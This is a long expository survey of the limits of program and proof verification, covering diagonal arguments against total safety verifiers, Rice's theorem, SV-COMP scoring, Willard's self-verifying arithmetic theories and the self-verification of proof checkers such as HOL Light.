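As before, programs have numbers, take a number as input and may output a number. Let the output 1 stand for some forbidden action, such as deleting the user's files. A program is safe if it does not output 1 on any input. Suppose that V is a total verifier that accepts or rejects every program. The program D ignores its input and does the following:

1. It computes its own number, d. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write D so that it does this.
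2. It runs V on d. Since V is total, this step ends with a verdict.
3. It outputs 1 if V accepted d, and 0 if V rejected d.

If V accepts D, then D outputs 1 and is unsafe, so V is not sound. If V rejects D, then D outputs 0 on every input and is safe, so V is not complete. These two errors may have very different consequences, and the designer of V can choose between them. If V rejects every program that it cannot verify as safe, its error about D is only a false alarm.

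We can also write the argument as a table with a row for each program and a column for each input. Let the entry E(a, x) be "unsafe" if program a outputs 1 on input x, and "safe" otherwise. Suppose a verifier could compute E. Then some program p could compute E(x, x) on input x and output 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". Row p would be the diagonal with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped, so E(p, p) would be a fixed point of the swap, which has none. This is Lawvere's proof for a single row, which would exist because a program in the table could run the verifier and reverse its verdict.

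Strachey (1965) published a three-line version of the argument for termination in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. It uses a routine that loops forever if the checking program classifies it as terminating, and stops otherwise. Turing had explained a proof to Strachey in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey forgot it and came to suspect it was long or complicated.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) used the same construction in computer security. Its "contradictory virus" runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". Cohen also showed that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Each variant runs the equivalence test on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0; if it is "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

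### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is extensional if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. Safety, as defined above, is extensional. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have an extensional property and others lack it, no total program can decide which programs have it.

To prove this, let s be a program with the property and u a program without it, and suppose a total verifier V decides the property. Let f(e) be u if V accepts e, and s if V rejects e. Since f is total and computable, Kleene's recursion theorem gives a number e such that programs e and f(e) compute the same partial function. If V accepts e, then e behaves like u and lacks the property. If V rejects e, then e behaves like s and has it. D is the case where u always outputs 1 and s always outputs 0.

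*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* instead derives the theorem from the halting problem. Suppose that programs that never halt lack the property, and again let s be a program that has it. Given a program a and an input w, we can write a new program that first runs a on w and then behaves like s. The new program has the property exactly when a halts on w, so a verifier for the property would solve the halting problem. If programs that never halt have the property, the same argument works with u in place of s.

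Rice (1953) stated the result for sets of numbers that programs can list, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Rice informally interpreted it to mean that no general method can extract any information about such a set from a program that lists it, although special methods exist for particular programs.

Rice also proved that no such V exists even if it has to be right only about programs that always halt, or only about primitive recursive ones. For example, given any machine M, consider the program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it is safe only if M never halts. Safety on all inputs is therefore undecidable even in a language in which every program halts.

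A universal verifier faces obstacles besides Rice's theorem. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks verifiers of language-model reasoning, points out that "arbitrary properties" would also include claims about the world, whose truth is not a formal question, and subjective judgements with no correct answer.

### Verifiers that may leave a question open

The arguments so far rely on several conditions:

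- V always returns one of two verdicts.
- V has to be both sound and complete.
- V has to judge every program, given only its code.
- A program that V judges can run V and still have the time and memory to act on the verdict.
- The property is extensional.
- Whatever the verdict is, the program can make it false.

A verifier can avoid the contradiction if it doesn't have to halt on every program. Suppose V runs a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and rejects it if it ever outputs 1. V eventually rejects every unsafe program and never rejects a safe one, but it never accepts any program. Since V never accepts D, D never outputs 1, and so V never rejects D either. D needs V's result to continue, so both programs run forever, which means that D is safe and V has made no error.

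Practical verifiers usually return "unknown" when they cannot decide whether a program is safe. This third verdict may seem not to help, because a set with three elements also has a map with no fixed point. One such map sends "safe" to "unsafe" and the other two verdicts to "safe". D can carry out this map by outputting 0 when the verdict is "unknown".

But D's safe behaviour does not contradict the verdict "unknown". The contradiction arose because V's verdict had to match D's behaviour, which is always either safe or unsafe. The new specification requires a match only when V gives a definite verdict, so V's verdicts no longer have to form the table E. The diagonal argument then proves only that a correct V must return "unknown" on D.

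A verifier that returns "unknown" on every program also meets this specification, so we have to measure how often a verifier gives a definite answer. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the largest comparison of this kind, which tested 61 verifiers for C programs using a collection of 36,402 tasks. Each task pairs a program with one of six properties, such as termination or the absence of certain memory errors. A verifier has 15 minutes of processor time per task.

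A verifier earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program has the property and 1 point for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 32 points if it reports that a faulty program is correct, and 16 points for a false alarm. It scores nothing if it reaches no verdict. A guess therefore gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%.

### Verifiers that judge text, proofs or finite systems

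A type checker decides a property of a program's text. Consider the expression "if 1 = 1 then 5 else 5 + 'a'". It always evaluates to 5, but a typical type checker rejects it because one branch adds a letter to a number. The expression "5" computes the same value and passes. So being well typed is not an extensional property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. D can run the type checker on its own text, but nothing D does afterwards changes whether that text is well typed.

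Type checking is useful because a language's designers can prove once that no well-typed program makes certain errors when it runs. The type checker is a sound verifier for the absence of those errors, but it is not complete, as the rejected expression shows.

A property can also be undecidable without being extensional. One of the competition's properties is that a program never calls a given function. Rice's theorem does not cover this property, because two programs with the same outputs can differ in whether they call the function. The construction of D still shows that the property is undecidable if we change D to call the function when V accepts D and not to call it when V rejects D. The same argument works for any property that D can control by what it does after V's verdict.

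Another kind of verifier requires a proof along with the program. Turing described a version of this for termination in 1949. The programmer supplies a quantity that is always a natural number and gets smaller at every step. Suppose a loop runs as long as two natural numbers, x and y, are both positive. Each pass either subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, or subtracts 1 from y. Then 2x + y falls by 1 on every pass, so the loop must end. Finding such a quantity can be hard, but checking this one takes two lines of algebra.

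More generally, let V accept a program if it comes with a valid proof in PA that the program is safe. Checking a proof is mechanical, so V always halts. (Real proof checkers work this way, and some can check proofs about their own code.) To apply the diagonal argument, let D search through all proofs and output 1 if it finds one that V accepts as a proof of D's safety. If there were such a proof, D would output 1, and PA could prove this by calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, D searches forever, and "D is safe" is true but unprovable in PA, like the Gödel sentence. V is then sound but not complete.

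The competition also uses evidence that is easier to check than to find. For many tasks, a verdict earns points only if it comes with a "witness", a file of evidence that a separate program, called a validator, can confirm. The organisers cut the time limit for validating a witness of correctness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve. But a validator, unlike a formal proof checker, can fail to reach a verdict.

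A model checker for finite systems can be total, sound and complete. Suppose a system has n bits of memory, and so 2ⁿ possible states, and that it receives no input and follows fixed rules. After 2ⁿ steps it must have repeated a state, and it will keep repeating the same cycle. If it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. A checker with enough memory to simulate the system and count the steps can decide whether the system is safe. The system doesn't have enough memory to run this checker on itself, so D is not among the systems that the checker checks.

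The method is not practical for all software, even though every real computer is finite. One gigabyte of memory has about 8.6 billion bits, so the number of its possible states has more than two billion digits. Model checkers for real systems rely on simplified models and on techniques that handle many states at once.

### Removing the power to reverse the verdict

D must also be able to do the opposite of the verdict. Suppose an operating system stops every program just before it would output 1. If V accepts D, then D stops without any output, so V was correct to accept it. Every program is safe on this system, so a verifier that accepts them all is correct. Rice's theorem does not apply because no program lacks the property.

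One can also change what the verdict means. Suppose V accepts a program only if the program would be safe after being accepted. V must reject D, because D outputs 1 when V accepts it. D then outputs 0, but the rejection is still correct because it was about what D would have done if accepted. D therefore no longer produces a contradiction, although the new question is still undecidable for programs in general, because a program can do anything after acceptance.

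*A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2005) also changes the question, replacing virus detection with "risk assessment of security hazards", which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

### Verifiers inside and outside the system

The argument from D applies to an independent verifier as well as to a system that verifies itself. V can run on a separate computer and be written in a different programming language, because D only needs to contain a copy of V or an interpreter that can run it. The argument requires D to refer to itself, but not V.

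Adding a second verifier to check the first one's verdicts does not help either. The two verifiers together form a single program, and we can build a new D that runs them both. Keeping V's code secret may prevent an attacker from writing D, but D still exists as a possible program, and V is still wrong about it.

We also cannot exclude D by forbidding programs that contain V, because a programmer can write the same computation in infinitely many ways. Cohen describes a virus that inserts random statements between its own instructions each time it copies itself. By Rice's theorem, no program can always tell whether another program computes the same function as V.

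An outside verifier has an advantage if it has something the judged programs lack, such as more time or memory. In theory, a verifier that could look up the correct answer to every halting question could judge all ordinary programs, but no program can supply those answers.

### Failure on some program and failure on a given program

Every total verifier V with two verdicts is wrong about some program D, but no single program makes every verifier wrong. For any given program, either the trivial verifier that accepts everything or the one that rejects everything is right, though the difficulty is knowing which.

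Even D may be easy for people to judge. If we run V on D and V rejects it, we know that D always outputs 0 and is safe. Let V′ be a verifier that accepts D and otherwise returns the same verdicts as V. Then V′ is right about D, because D runs V, not V′. But V′ is wrong about another program, D′, which runs V′ and does the opposite of its verdict.

Cohen found the same pattern with viruses. A detector can recognise a particular virus by looking for 1234567 in the first line of a file, but the virus writer can then change the line to 123456. Any given virus can be caught by some detector, but no single detector catches every virus.

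V can also give the correct answer about its own code. Suppose that V returns 2 to accept a program and 3 to reject it. V is safe because it never outputs 1, and we can prove this briefly from its source code. By the recursion theorem, we can write V so that it returns 2 when its input is its own number. V then correctly certifies its own safety, and we can prove that it does.

V's safety is different from its soundness. PA can prove that a verifier that checks proofs in PA and uses the same two outputs never outputs 1, and the verifier will accept that proof. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the verifier is sound. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the false claim that a program that always outputs 1 is safe, and the verifier would accept that program. A proof in PA that the verifier is sound would therefore yield a proof in PA of Con(PA), which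 the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Time limits and iterated self-certification

Suppose V has to decide only whether a program outputs 1 within T steps. V can decide this by running the program for T steps. Rice's theorem does not apply because the property is not extensional. Two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them outputs 1 within T steps.

The diagonal argument still gives a lower limit on the time V needs. Let V take t steps to judge D, and let D need c further steps to compute its own code and act on the verdict. If t + c is at most T, D has time to do the opposite of what V predicts, and V is wrong. So if V is right about every program, t + c must be greater than T. A verifier with enough time avoids the problem because D reaches the T-step limit before it can act on the verdict. D then does not output 1 within T steps, and V correctly accepts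 it. Complexity theorists use a similar argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* reaches a stronger conclusion, that no machine limited to T steps can decide whether it itself halts within T steps. The paper first considers a machine that decides whether an arbitrary machine A halts within T steps. Since A might halt exactly at step T, the deciding machine must follow all T steps, and it needs at least one more to answer. The paper then uses Kleene's recursion theorem to apply this minimum of T + 1 steps to a machine that decides this about itself.

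This last step does not follow. The minimum applies to the worst case among all machines, and a given machine may be much easier to judge. A machine that immediately outputs "yes, I halt within T steps" and stops gives a correct verdict about itself, as long as T steps are enough to write it. The figure of T + 1 is also too precise, because a machine with more tape symbols can often carry out several steps of a particular long-running machine in one step.

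The paper next defines an operator that extends a record of a machine's run by one step. The record contains 0 for each step at which the machine has not yet halted and 1 for each step from then on. For a machine that halts at step 3, counting from step 0, the successive records are:

- 0
- 0, 0
- 0, 0, 0
- 0, 0, 0, 1
- 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

Applying the operator to a finite record makes it longer, so no finite record is a fixed point. The paper obtains the infinite record, which is a fixed point, from Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which constructs the least fixed point of a continuous operator.

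The paper calls the infinite record "not finitely computable". No finite run can write out the whole record, but a program can compute entry k, for any k, by running the machine for k steps. However, no program can decide for every machine whether its record ever contains a 1. The paper also reaches this conclusion, but its proof again confuses a single machine with all machines. The proof assumes that some program correctly reports, within a time limit, that a given machine never halts, and tries to derive a contradiction. But a program that immediately outputs "it never halts" is correct for any such machine.

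In a closing remark, the paper describes the argument behind the time overhead as an instance of Lawvere's theorem, because no map from the machine's states reaches every function on those states. This is Cantor's theorem, which holds for every set with at least two elements regardless of the machine's speed, so it cannot explain why a verdict takes an extra step.

To apply Lawvere's theorem, we need a table and a map with no fixed point, and the paper gives neither. A suitable table has E(a, x) = 1 if program a halts on input x within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The map swaps 0 and 1. If some program halted within T steps on every input x exactly when E(x, x) = 0, its row would be the flipped diagonal, and the swap would have a fixed point. So no program can do this. The result concerns a single program that must handle every x, so it does not prevent a particular machine from correctly predicting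 that it will halt in time.

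## Willard's theories that assert their own consistency, 1993 to 2020

A program that correctly certifies its own safety is easy to write, and so is an axiom stating that the theory containing it is consistent, but adding such an axiom usually makes the theory inconsistent. From 1993 on, Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, investigated which theories can contain such an axiom and remain consistent.

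In 1938, Kleene found a general method for constructing theories that assert their own consistency. For a theory T, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T together with S". The theory T + S then proves its own consistency. But if T is PA, the second incompleteness theorem implies that T + S is inconsistent, so S is false. A self-verifying theory must also be consistent, and Kleene's method doesn't guarantee this.

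### The axioms of IS_D(β)

*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes a family of systems called IS_D(β), where β is a stronger theory, such as a version of PA, and D is a method of proof.

The language of these systems has addition, doubling, and six operations whose results never exceed their largest input, such as subtraction and rounded division. It has no symbol for multiplication, but it can express the relation "x times y is z" through division. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard 2013) shows that, for positive x and y, the relation holds when z/x rounds down to y and (z − 1)/x rounds down to something smaller. For example, 3 times 4 is 12 because 12/3 is 4 and 11/3 rounds down to 3. But 3 times 4 is not 13, because 13/3 and 12/3 both round down to 4.

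A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has the property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. The commutative law of multiplication has a Π1 counterpart in Willard's language: for all x, y and z, if x times y is z, then y times x is z. This sentence does not imply that x and y have a product. The sentence "every two numbers have a product" is not among the axioms. It is not Π1, because it sets no limit on how large the product may be.

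The axioms come in four groups:

- Group 0 defines 0, 1, addition and doubling.
- Group 1 is a finite set of Π1 sentences that together prove every true sentence whose quantifiers all have explicit upper limits. A finite calculation can settle any such sentence.
- Group 2 contains, for each Π1 sentence H, the axiom "for every number p, if p codes a Hilbert-style proof of H from β, then H".
- Group 3 is a single axiom: no Π1 sentence and its negation both have proofs, by method D, from Groups 0, 1 and 2 together with this axiom.

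A Hilbert-style proof is the ordinary kind, in which K may follow from earlier lines H and H → K. Suppose β proves a Π1 sentence H, and p codes the proof. IS_D(β) can confirm by calculation that p codes a proof of H, and the Group 2 axioms then yield H. So IS_D(β) proves every Π1 theorem of β. If β is PA + Con(PA), for example, IS_D(β) proves the counterpart of Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. The Group 2 axioms resemble the self-trust sentences □H → H, but they concern proofs in β rather than in IS_D(β).

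Willard later found a version with finitely many axioms, but for each Π1 theorem H of β, it proves only that every number passes a certain test involving the code of H. PA can prove that this is equivalent to H, but Willard's weaker system may be unable to.

### Why the system stays consistent

Willard proved that IS_D(β) is consistent if the axioms of β are true of the natural numbers and D is the method of semantic tableaux. A tableau proof of H is a tree that starts from the negation of H. Each later line is an axiom or follows from a line above it, and a line of the form "K or M" allows the tree to split into one branch with K and another with M. The proof is finished when every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux prove the same theorems as Hilbert-style proofs, but they cannot reuse a proved theorem as a lemma, so they may be much longer.

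The argument is simplest for Willard's original system of 1993, whose Group 3 axiom states only that 0 = 1 has no tableau proof. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, gives a proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the system is inconsistent, and let p be the smallest code of a tableau proof of 0 = 1.
2. Some numbers appear by name in the axioms that this proof uses. They are all smaller than √p, because p has to encode their names. The proof can introduce further numbers by adding earlier ones, but each addition at most doubles the largest number so far. A proof with code p has room for fewer than (log₂ p)/3 such steps, so every number in it is smaller than p^(1/3) × p^(1/2), and therefore smaller than p.
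3. The axioms of Groups 0, 1 and 2 are true. The Group 3 axiom is false, since p codes a proof of 0 = 1, but it holds for every number smaller than p.
4. So every axiom in the proof holds for the numbers that the proof uses. Whenever the tree forks, at least one side also holds for them. We can therefore follow a branch from top to bottom along which every sentence holds.
5. But every branch of a finished tableau contains a sentence and its negation, which cannot both hold. So there is no such p.

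If the system could also multiply, step 2 would fail. A sequence that starts at 2 and adds each number to itself to get the next reaches 2^(n+1) after n steps. If it multiplies each number by itself instead, it reaches 2^(2^n). Either definition takes n + 1 lines, counting the starting value.

| n | Lines in the definition | Binary digits of 2^(n+1) | Binary digits of 2^(2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 33 |
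| 10 | 11 | 12 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 1,048,577 |

A number can encode its own definition only if it has enough digits. If each line takes 50 binary digits to encode, the definition for n = 20 takes 1,050 digits. The number 2^(2^20) has almost a thousand times that many, but 2^21 has only 22. Willard notes that even two digits per line would be too many for the slower sequence. With multiplication, a proof with code p could therefore introduce numbers larger than p and apply the false Group 3 axiom to p itself.

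Willard asks whether such numbers are natural from an engineer's point of view, and writes that once n exceeds 100, 2^(2^n) has more binary digits than the universe has atoms. The threshold of 100 is too low, since on the usual estimate of about 10^80 atoms, n would have to be at least 266. But practical computing rarely needs such growth. Willard's systems can prove that rounded multiplication, as in a computer's floating-point arithmetic, always has a result. They can also multiply exactly if the product is split into two halves. For example, 13 times 11 is 143, or 1101 times 1011 is 10001111 in binary. The halves of the product are 1000 and 1111, and neither is longer than the numbers multiplied.

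### Which operations and which proofs

An operation is total in a theory if the theory proves that the operation always has a result. A theory in which successor is not total may still prove that each particular number, such as 5, has a successor, but it does not prove that every number has one. The table shows whether a consistent theory with the usual laws of arithmetic can assert the consistency of its own proofs. "Yes" means that some theories can.

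| Total operations | Tableau proofs | Hilbert-style proofs |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| successor | yes | no |
| successor and addition | yes | no |
| successor, addition and multiplication | no, in most cases | no |

The argument from growth covers the first three entries for tableaux, because without addition the numbers in a proof grow even more slowly. For Hilbert-style proofs, Willard (2001) constructs a system in which not even successor is total. Most theories that prove multiplication is total cannot assert their own tableau consistency, which Willard proved by strengthening work of Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski. Herbrand proofs, which can be exponentially longer than tableaux, allow an exception. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) describes some unusual systems that can prove multiplication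 is total and still assert that their Herbrand proofs are consistent.

The negative results for Hilbert-style proofs go back to Pavel Pudlák, who proved in 1985 that no consistent extension of Q whose axioms a program can list proves its own consistency. Q is too weak for the usual proof of the derivability conditions, so Pudlák used an initial segment of the numbers that Q can define. The segment contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, and a stronger arithmetic holds in it. If no number codes a proof of a contradiction, no number in the segment does. So if Q proved its own consistency, it would contain a copy of the stronger arithmetic together with the statement that Q is consistent, and Gödel's argument would apply to the copy.

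In 1994 Robert Solovay told Willard by telephone that the result requires only that successor be total and that addition and multiplication, as relations, obey their usual laws. Solovay never published the proof, so Willard wrote up a version. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, explains that successor has to be total because Pudlák's method repeatedly shortens the initial segment.

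Lemmas make Hilbert-style proofs more powerful because they can produce fast growth from slow operations. Let L₀ be the statement that every number v has a double. Applying L₀ twice proves L₁, that 4v exists, and applying L₁ twice proves L₂, that 16v exists. After n such lemmas, each with a short proof from the one before, 2^(2^n) × v is proved to exist, even though addition is the only operation used. A tableau cannot store the lemmas, so it has to carry out the doublings one at a time. Willard proved that IS_D(β) stays consistent when tableaux are extended with Π1 lemmas, but becomes inconsistent with lemmas like L₁, which say that for every number there is another.

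The 2020 paper shows that a small change is enough to cross this line. The change is to let a tableau contain "K or not K" as an axiom, for any sentence K. This law of the excluded middle is already a theorem of tableau logic, so adding it does not affect which sentences follow from given axioms, but it does shorten proofs. Given proofs of K and of K → M, we can prove M by starting from "not M" and forking on "K or not K". The proof of K → M leads to a contradiction on the branch with K, and the proof of K leads to one on the branch with "not K". The new proof is about as long as the two old ones together, so these tableaux can use lemmas almost as efficiently as Hilbert-style proofs.

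Pudlák and Solovay's argument then shows that IS_D(β) is inconsistent if D is this extended method and β proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication. Its Group 3 axiom is now a claim about the shorter proofs. Willard found that the system remains consistent if the new axioms cover only sentences whose quantifiers have explicit limits, but not if they also cover sentences of the form "for every number there is another such that ...". In 2020 Willard conjectured, but had not proved, that the system would remain consistent if Π1 sentences were allowed.

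Theories can also fail to prove consistency statements for reasons unrelated to self-reference. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (Visser, 2026) re-examines a 1976 result about PA⁻, a theory with total addition and multiplication but no induction. PA⁻ cannot prove the consistency of a toy theory that has only two sentences, ⊥ (a falsehood) and ⊥ → ⊥, and whose single axiom is ⊥ → ⊥. The toy theory is consistent because ⊥ follows only from an earlier ⊥. But PA⁻ also has models with infinitely large numbers, and in one of them a number codes an infinite "proof" of ⊥. It begins with an endless run of ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with a run of ⊥ that has no first member, so each ⊥ follows from an earlier one. Ruling out such a proof requires induction. The result depends on how PA⁻ codes sequences, but its proof does not use a diagonal argument.

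### The role of diagonalisation

Willard's Group 3 axiom refers to itself, and he uses the fixed-point theorem to construct it. He writes in the 2001 paper that the encoding "involves a diagonalization construction". A common account is therefore mistaken in holding that his theories escape Gödel's theorem because they can formalize provability but not diagonalisation, which supposedly requires total multiplication.

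The diagonal lemma needs very little arithmetic. Pakhomov points out that even R proves it, and the axioms of R are hardly more than facts about particular numbers. Groups 0 and 1 supply facts of the same kind, so Willard's theory can probably prove the lemma itself, although Willard applies the fixed-point theorem from outside the theory.

Gödel's argument fails at a step after the diagonal lemma. A consistent theory that has the diagonal lemma and proves its own consistency must violate at least one of the derivability conditions. IS_D(β) satisfies D1, as PA does, so it must violate D2 or D3. Under both conditions, if certain proofs exist, then so does another, which may be much longer. With addition alone, the theory may be unable to prove that there is a number large enough to code the longer proof. The theory can therefore have self-referential sentences, but slow growth prevents the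 derivation of a contradiction from them.

### A consistency theorem without a special axiom

Pakhomov calls Willard's theories "not completely natural" because some of their axioms come from the diagonal lemma, and offers a set theory, H_<ω, that proves its own consistency as a theorem. Under its axioms, sets with the same members are equal, any condition picks out a subset of a given set, and every set has a level in a hierarchy where each level contains all the subsets of the one below. The theory also includes, for each n, an axiom that the number n exists. It has no axiom that every number has a successor, so its consistency theorem can cover Hilbert-style proofs without contradicting Solovay's result.

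Any one proof uses only finitely many axioms, and those axioms hold in some finite collection of sets. For a proof with code p, a collection whose size is a tower of about p exponents is large enough. Most weak theories cannot construct a collection that large, but H_<ω has one whenever p exists, because numbers are sets and the level of the hierarchy that belongs to p already has that many members. So H_<ω can prove that if p exists, then p does not code a proof of a contradiction.

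Sergei Artemov, in *Provability of Consistency*, instead keeps PA at full strength and changes how it expresses consistency.

### What such an axiom is worth

Georg Kreisel argued that a very weak theory cannot express its own consistency. The usual consistency sentence would express only an algebraic property in a theory such as Q, which cannot prove that x + y = y + x, because the theory cannot prove basic facts about proofs. If that were right, Willard's Group 3 axiom might not mean what it appears to mean. Visser replies that a sentence can take its meaning from the natural numbers, regardless of what the theory can prove. Mathematicians who ask whether a theorem can be proved without the axiom of choice, for example, do not assume that its meaning changes in the weaker theory. On this view, which seems right, the Group 3 axiom does state that certain proofs never contradict each other.

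However, having the axiom does not show that it is true. Let β be PA, and assume that PA is consistent. Then IS_D(β) is consistent with ordinary tableaux but inconsistent with excluded middle added as an axiom. Both systems assert their own consistency, and they differ only in the proof method that Group 3 mentions.

The evidence that IS_D(β) is consistent comes from Willard's proof, which works outside the system and assumes that the axioms of β are true. If β is PA, it is enough to assume that PA is consistent, because a consistent extension of PA has no false Π1 theorems. If a Π1 sentence is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can confirm this by calculation. PA can prove that if PA is consistent, then so is IS_D(PA), but it cannot prove that PA is consistent. Willard answers that people believe PA is consistent anyway, and that the consistency of IS_D(PA) is just as certain.

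IS_D(PA) is also no more certain than PA. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every Π1 sentence, including false ones, and Group 2 would make them all provable in IS_D(PA). So IS_D(PA) is consistent exactly when PA is. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) remarks that we would not gain much from a theory that proves its own consistency, and suggests that the more compelling form of the second theorem is that no theory proves the consistency of a stronger one. Very weak theories can be exceptions to that form as well. If the axioms saying that each number exists are removed from Pakhomov's theory, the weaker theory that remains still proves the consistency of the full theory.

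A system that asserts its own consistency may also be unable to prove that all its theorems are true. Willard proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems in which not even successor is total. If such a system is consistent and proves PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division, it cannot prove "if H is provable, then H" for every Π1 sentence H. Willard's systems can prove a restricted version, in which a proof that every number has a property implies only that the property holds for every number smaller than the square root of some number. In ordinary arithmetic that includes all numbers, but these systems cannot prove this because they cannot prove that every number has a square.

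Once IS_D(β) has proved a Π1 sentence, its consistency axiom lets a program that reasons from the system conclude that the negation has no proof and stop looking for one. Willard thought that people must have some "almost instinctive form of faith" in their own consistency to think at all, and suggested that AI systems would work better with a similar awareness. But a program that reasoned from the inconsistent version of IS_D(β) would stop its search for the same reason, even though the negation has a proof in that version.

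## Proof checkers verified by proof checkers, 2006 to 2026

The proof checkers that mathematicians and engineers use are based on theories much stronger than Willard's. If these theories are consistent, none of them can prove its own consistency. But a proof checker is also a program, and it can contain mistakes unrelated to its underlying theory. Since 2006, researchers have used proof checkers to rule out such mistakes in other checkers, and sometimes in the checker they were using.

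These systems are large, so their designers try to make correctness depend only on a small part, the kernel. In a design that goes back to Edinburgh LCF, theorems have their own data type, and only the kernel can create objects of that type. The rest of the system can propose steps, but a mistake there cannot produce a false theorem. Other systems write out a complete proof, which a separate and much simpler program can check.

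Anyone who relies on a checker's verdicts relies on three claims:

- The code implements the rules, so the checker accepts a proof only if the rules of the theory allow every step.
- The rules are consistent.
- The compiled program, which is what the computer actually runs, matches the code.

The second incompleteness theorem restricts only proofs of consistency. PA can prove that a checker correctly implements the rules of an inconsistent theory, and such a checker will rightly accept a proof of 0 = 1. The theory's consistency also doesn't affect whether a compiled program matches its code, which depends on the compiler and the processor.

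Circularity is a more basic worry. A program that accepts everything will accept a proof of its own correctness, so a checker's acceptance of such a proof is evidence only if we have some other reason to trust the checker.

### How Harrison proved HOL consistent

HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic (HOL), which allows quantification over functions and properties as well as individuals. Its kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel.

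HOL has two basic types, bool for truth values and ind for individuals. For any two types, it also has a type of functions from one to the other. The kernel has ten rules of inference, and HOL adds three axioms. One of these, the axiom of infinity, states that ind has infinitely many members.

HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two nearby results. HOL with an extra axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent, and ordinary HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. Both proofs interpret the logic in a universe of sets:

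1. Choose a set of individuals, and a universe large enough for everything that follows.
2. Assign a set to each type. The type bool gets the set {true, false}, ind gets the chosen set, and a function type gets the set of all functions between the two sets concerned.
3. Assign a value to each expression. A variable can have any value in the set for its type.
4. Show that each rule leads from true statements only to true statements, and that the axioms are true.
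5. The formula "every proposition is true" has the value false, so it has no proof.

The choice of universe is the only part of the proof that needs more than HOL can prove. If ind is infinite, then ind → bool has as many members as there are sets of natural numbers, (ind → bool) → bool has as many as there are sets of those sets, and so on. HOL has a type of each of these sizes, but the proof needs a single type large enough for all of them, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. Similarly, PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, but not for all sentences at once.

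Axiom I supplies the missing universe. It states that there is a collection that is larger than the set of natural numbers and has more members than any smaller set has subsets. Standard set theory proves that such collections exist, so a mathematician who accepts it has no reason to reject I. But HOL with axiom I cannot prove its own consistency, and that proof would need a still larger universe.

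Without the axiom of infinity, a much smaller universe is enough. If ind has one member, every type is finite. For example, bool has 2 members, bool → bool has 4, and (bool → bool) → bool has 16. The natural numbers can serve as the universe because ordinary HOL proves that a finite set has only finitely many subsets. The rest of the argument is the same, except that the version using axiom I must also show at the end that the axiom of infinity is true.

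Harrison considers the consistency of HOL without the axiom of infinity worth proving, even though that system is too weak for most mathematics. His reason is that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and these bugs led to contradictions with or without the axiom.

For example, a variable in HOL Light consists of a name and a type, so an x of type bool and an x of type α are different variables. The function λx:bool. x:α therefore ignores its input and returns the other x. For any truth value b,

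(λx:bool. x:α)(b) = x:α.

Here α stands for any type, and one of the kernel's rules lets us replace it with bool. If the kernel only rewrites the type, the two variables become the same one, and the function becomes the identity. The equation then becomes b = x for any truth values b and x, so true equals false. A correct kernel first renames the variable that the function binds. The code that does this is the most intricate in the kernel, and Harrison wrote that the practical worries had been about this code, which the proof settled.

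Harrison's model does not cover the kernel's rules for defining new constants and types or model the OCaml language in detail, and it assumes that the code always terminates. These simplifications hide one gap that Harrison knew about. OCaml let a program alter a string of text in place, so the protection around the kernel's data was imperfect.

A bug in HOL Light could also have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would show up in this one proof. Steven Obua had also made it possible to export HOL Light's proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a checker for a similar logic with a very different internal design. This second reply is stronger because it provides evidence from outside HOL Light.

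### From Milawa to Lean4Lean

Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation describes Milawa, whose original checker accepts only proofs in a few primitive rules. These proofs can be enormous, so Davis wrote a series of checkers that accept larger and larger steps. Before switching to a new checker, the user must give Milawa a proof that if the new checker accepts a proof of a sentence, that sentence also has a proof in the primitive rules.

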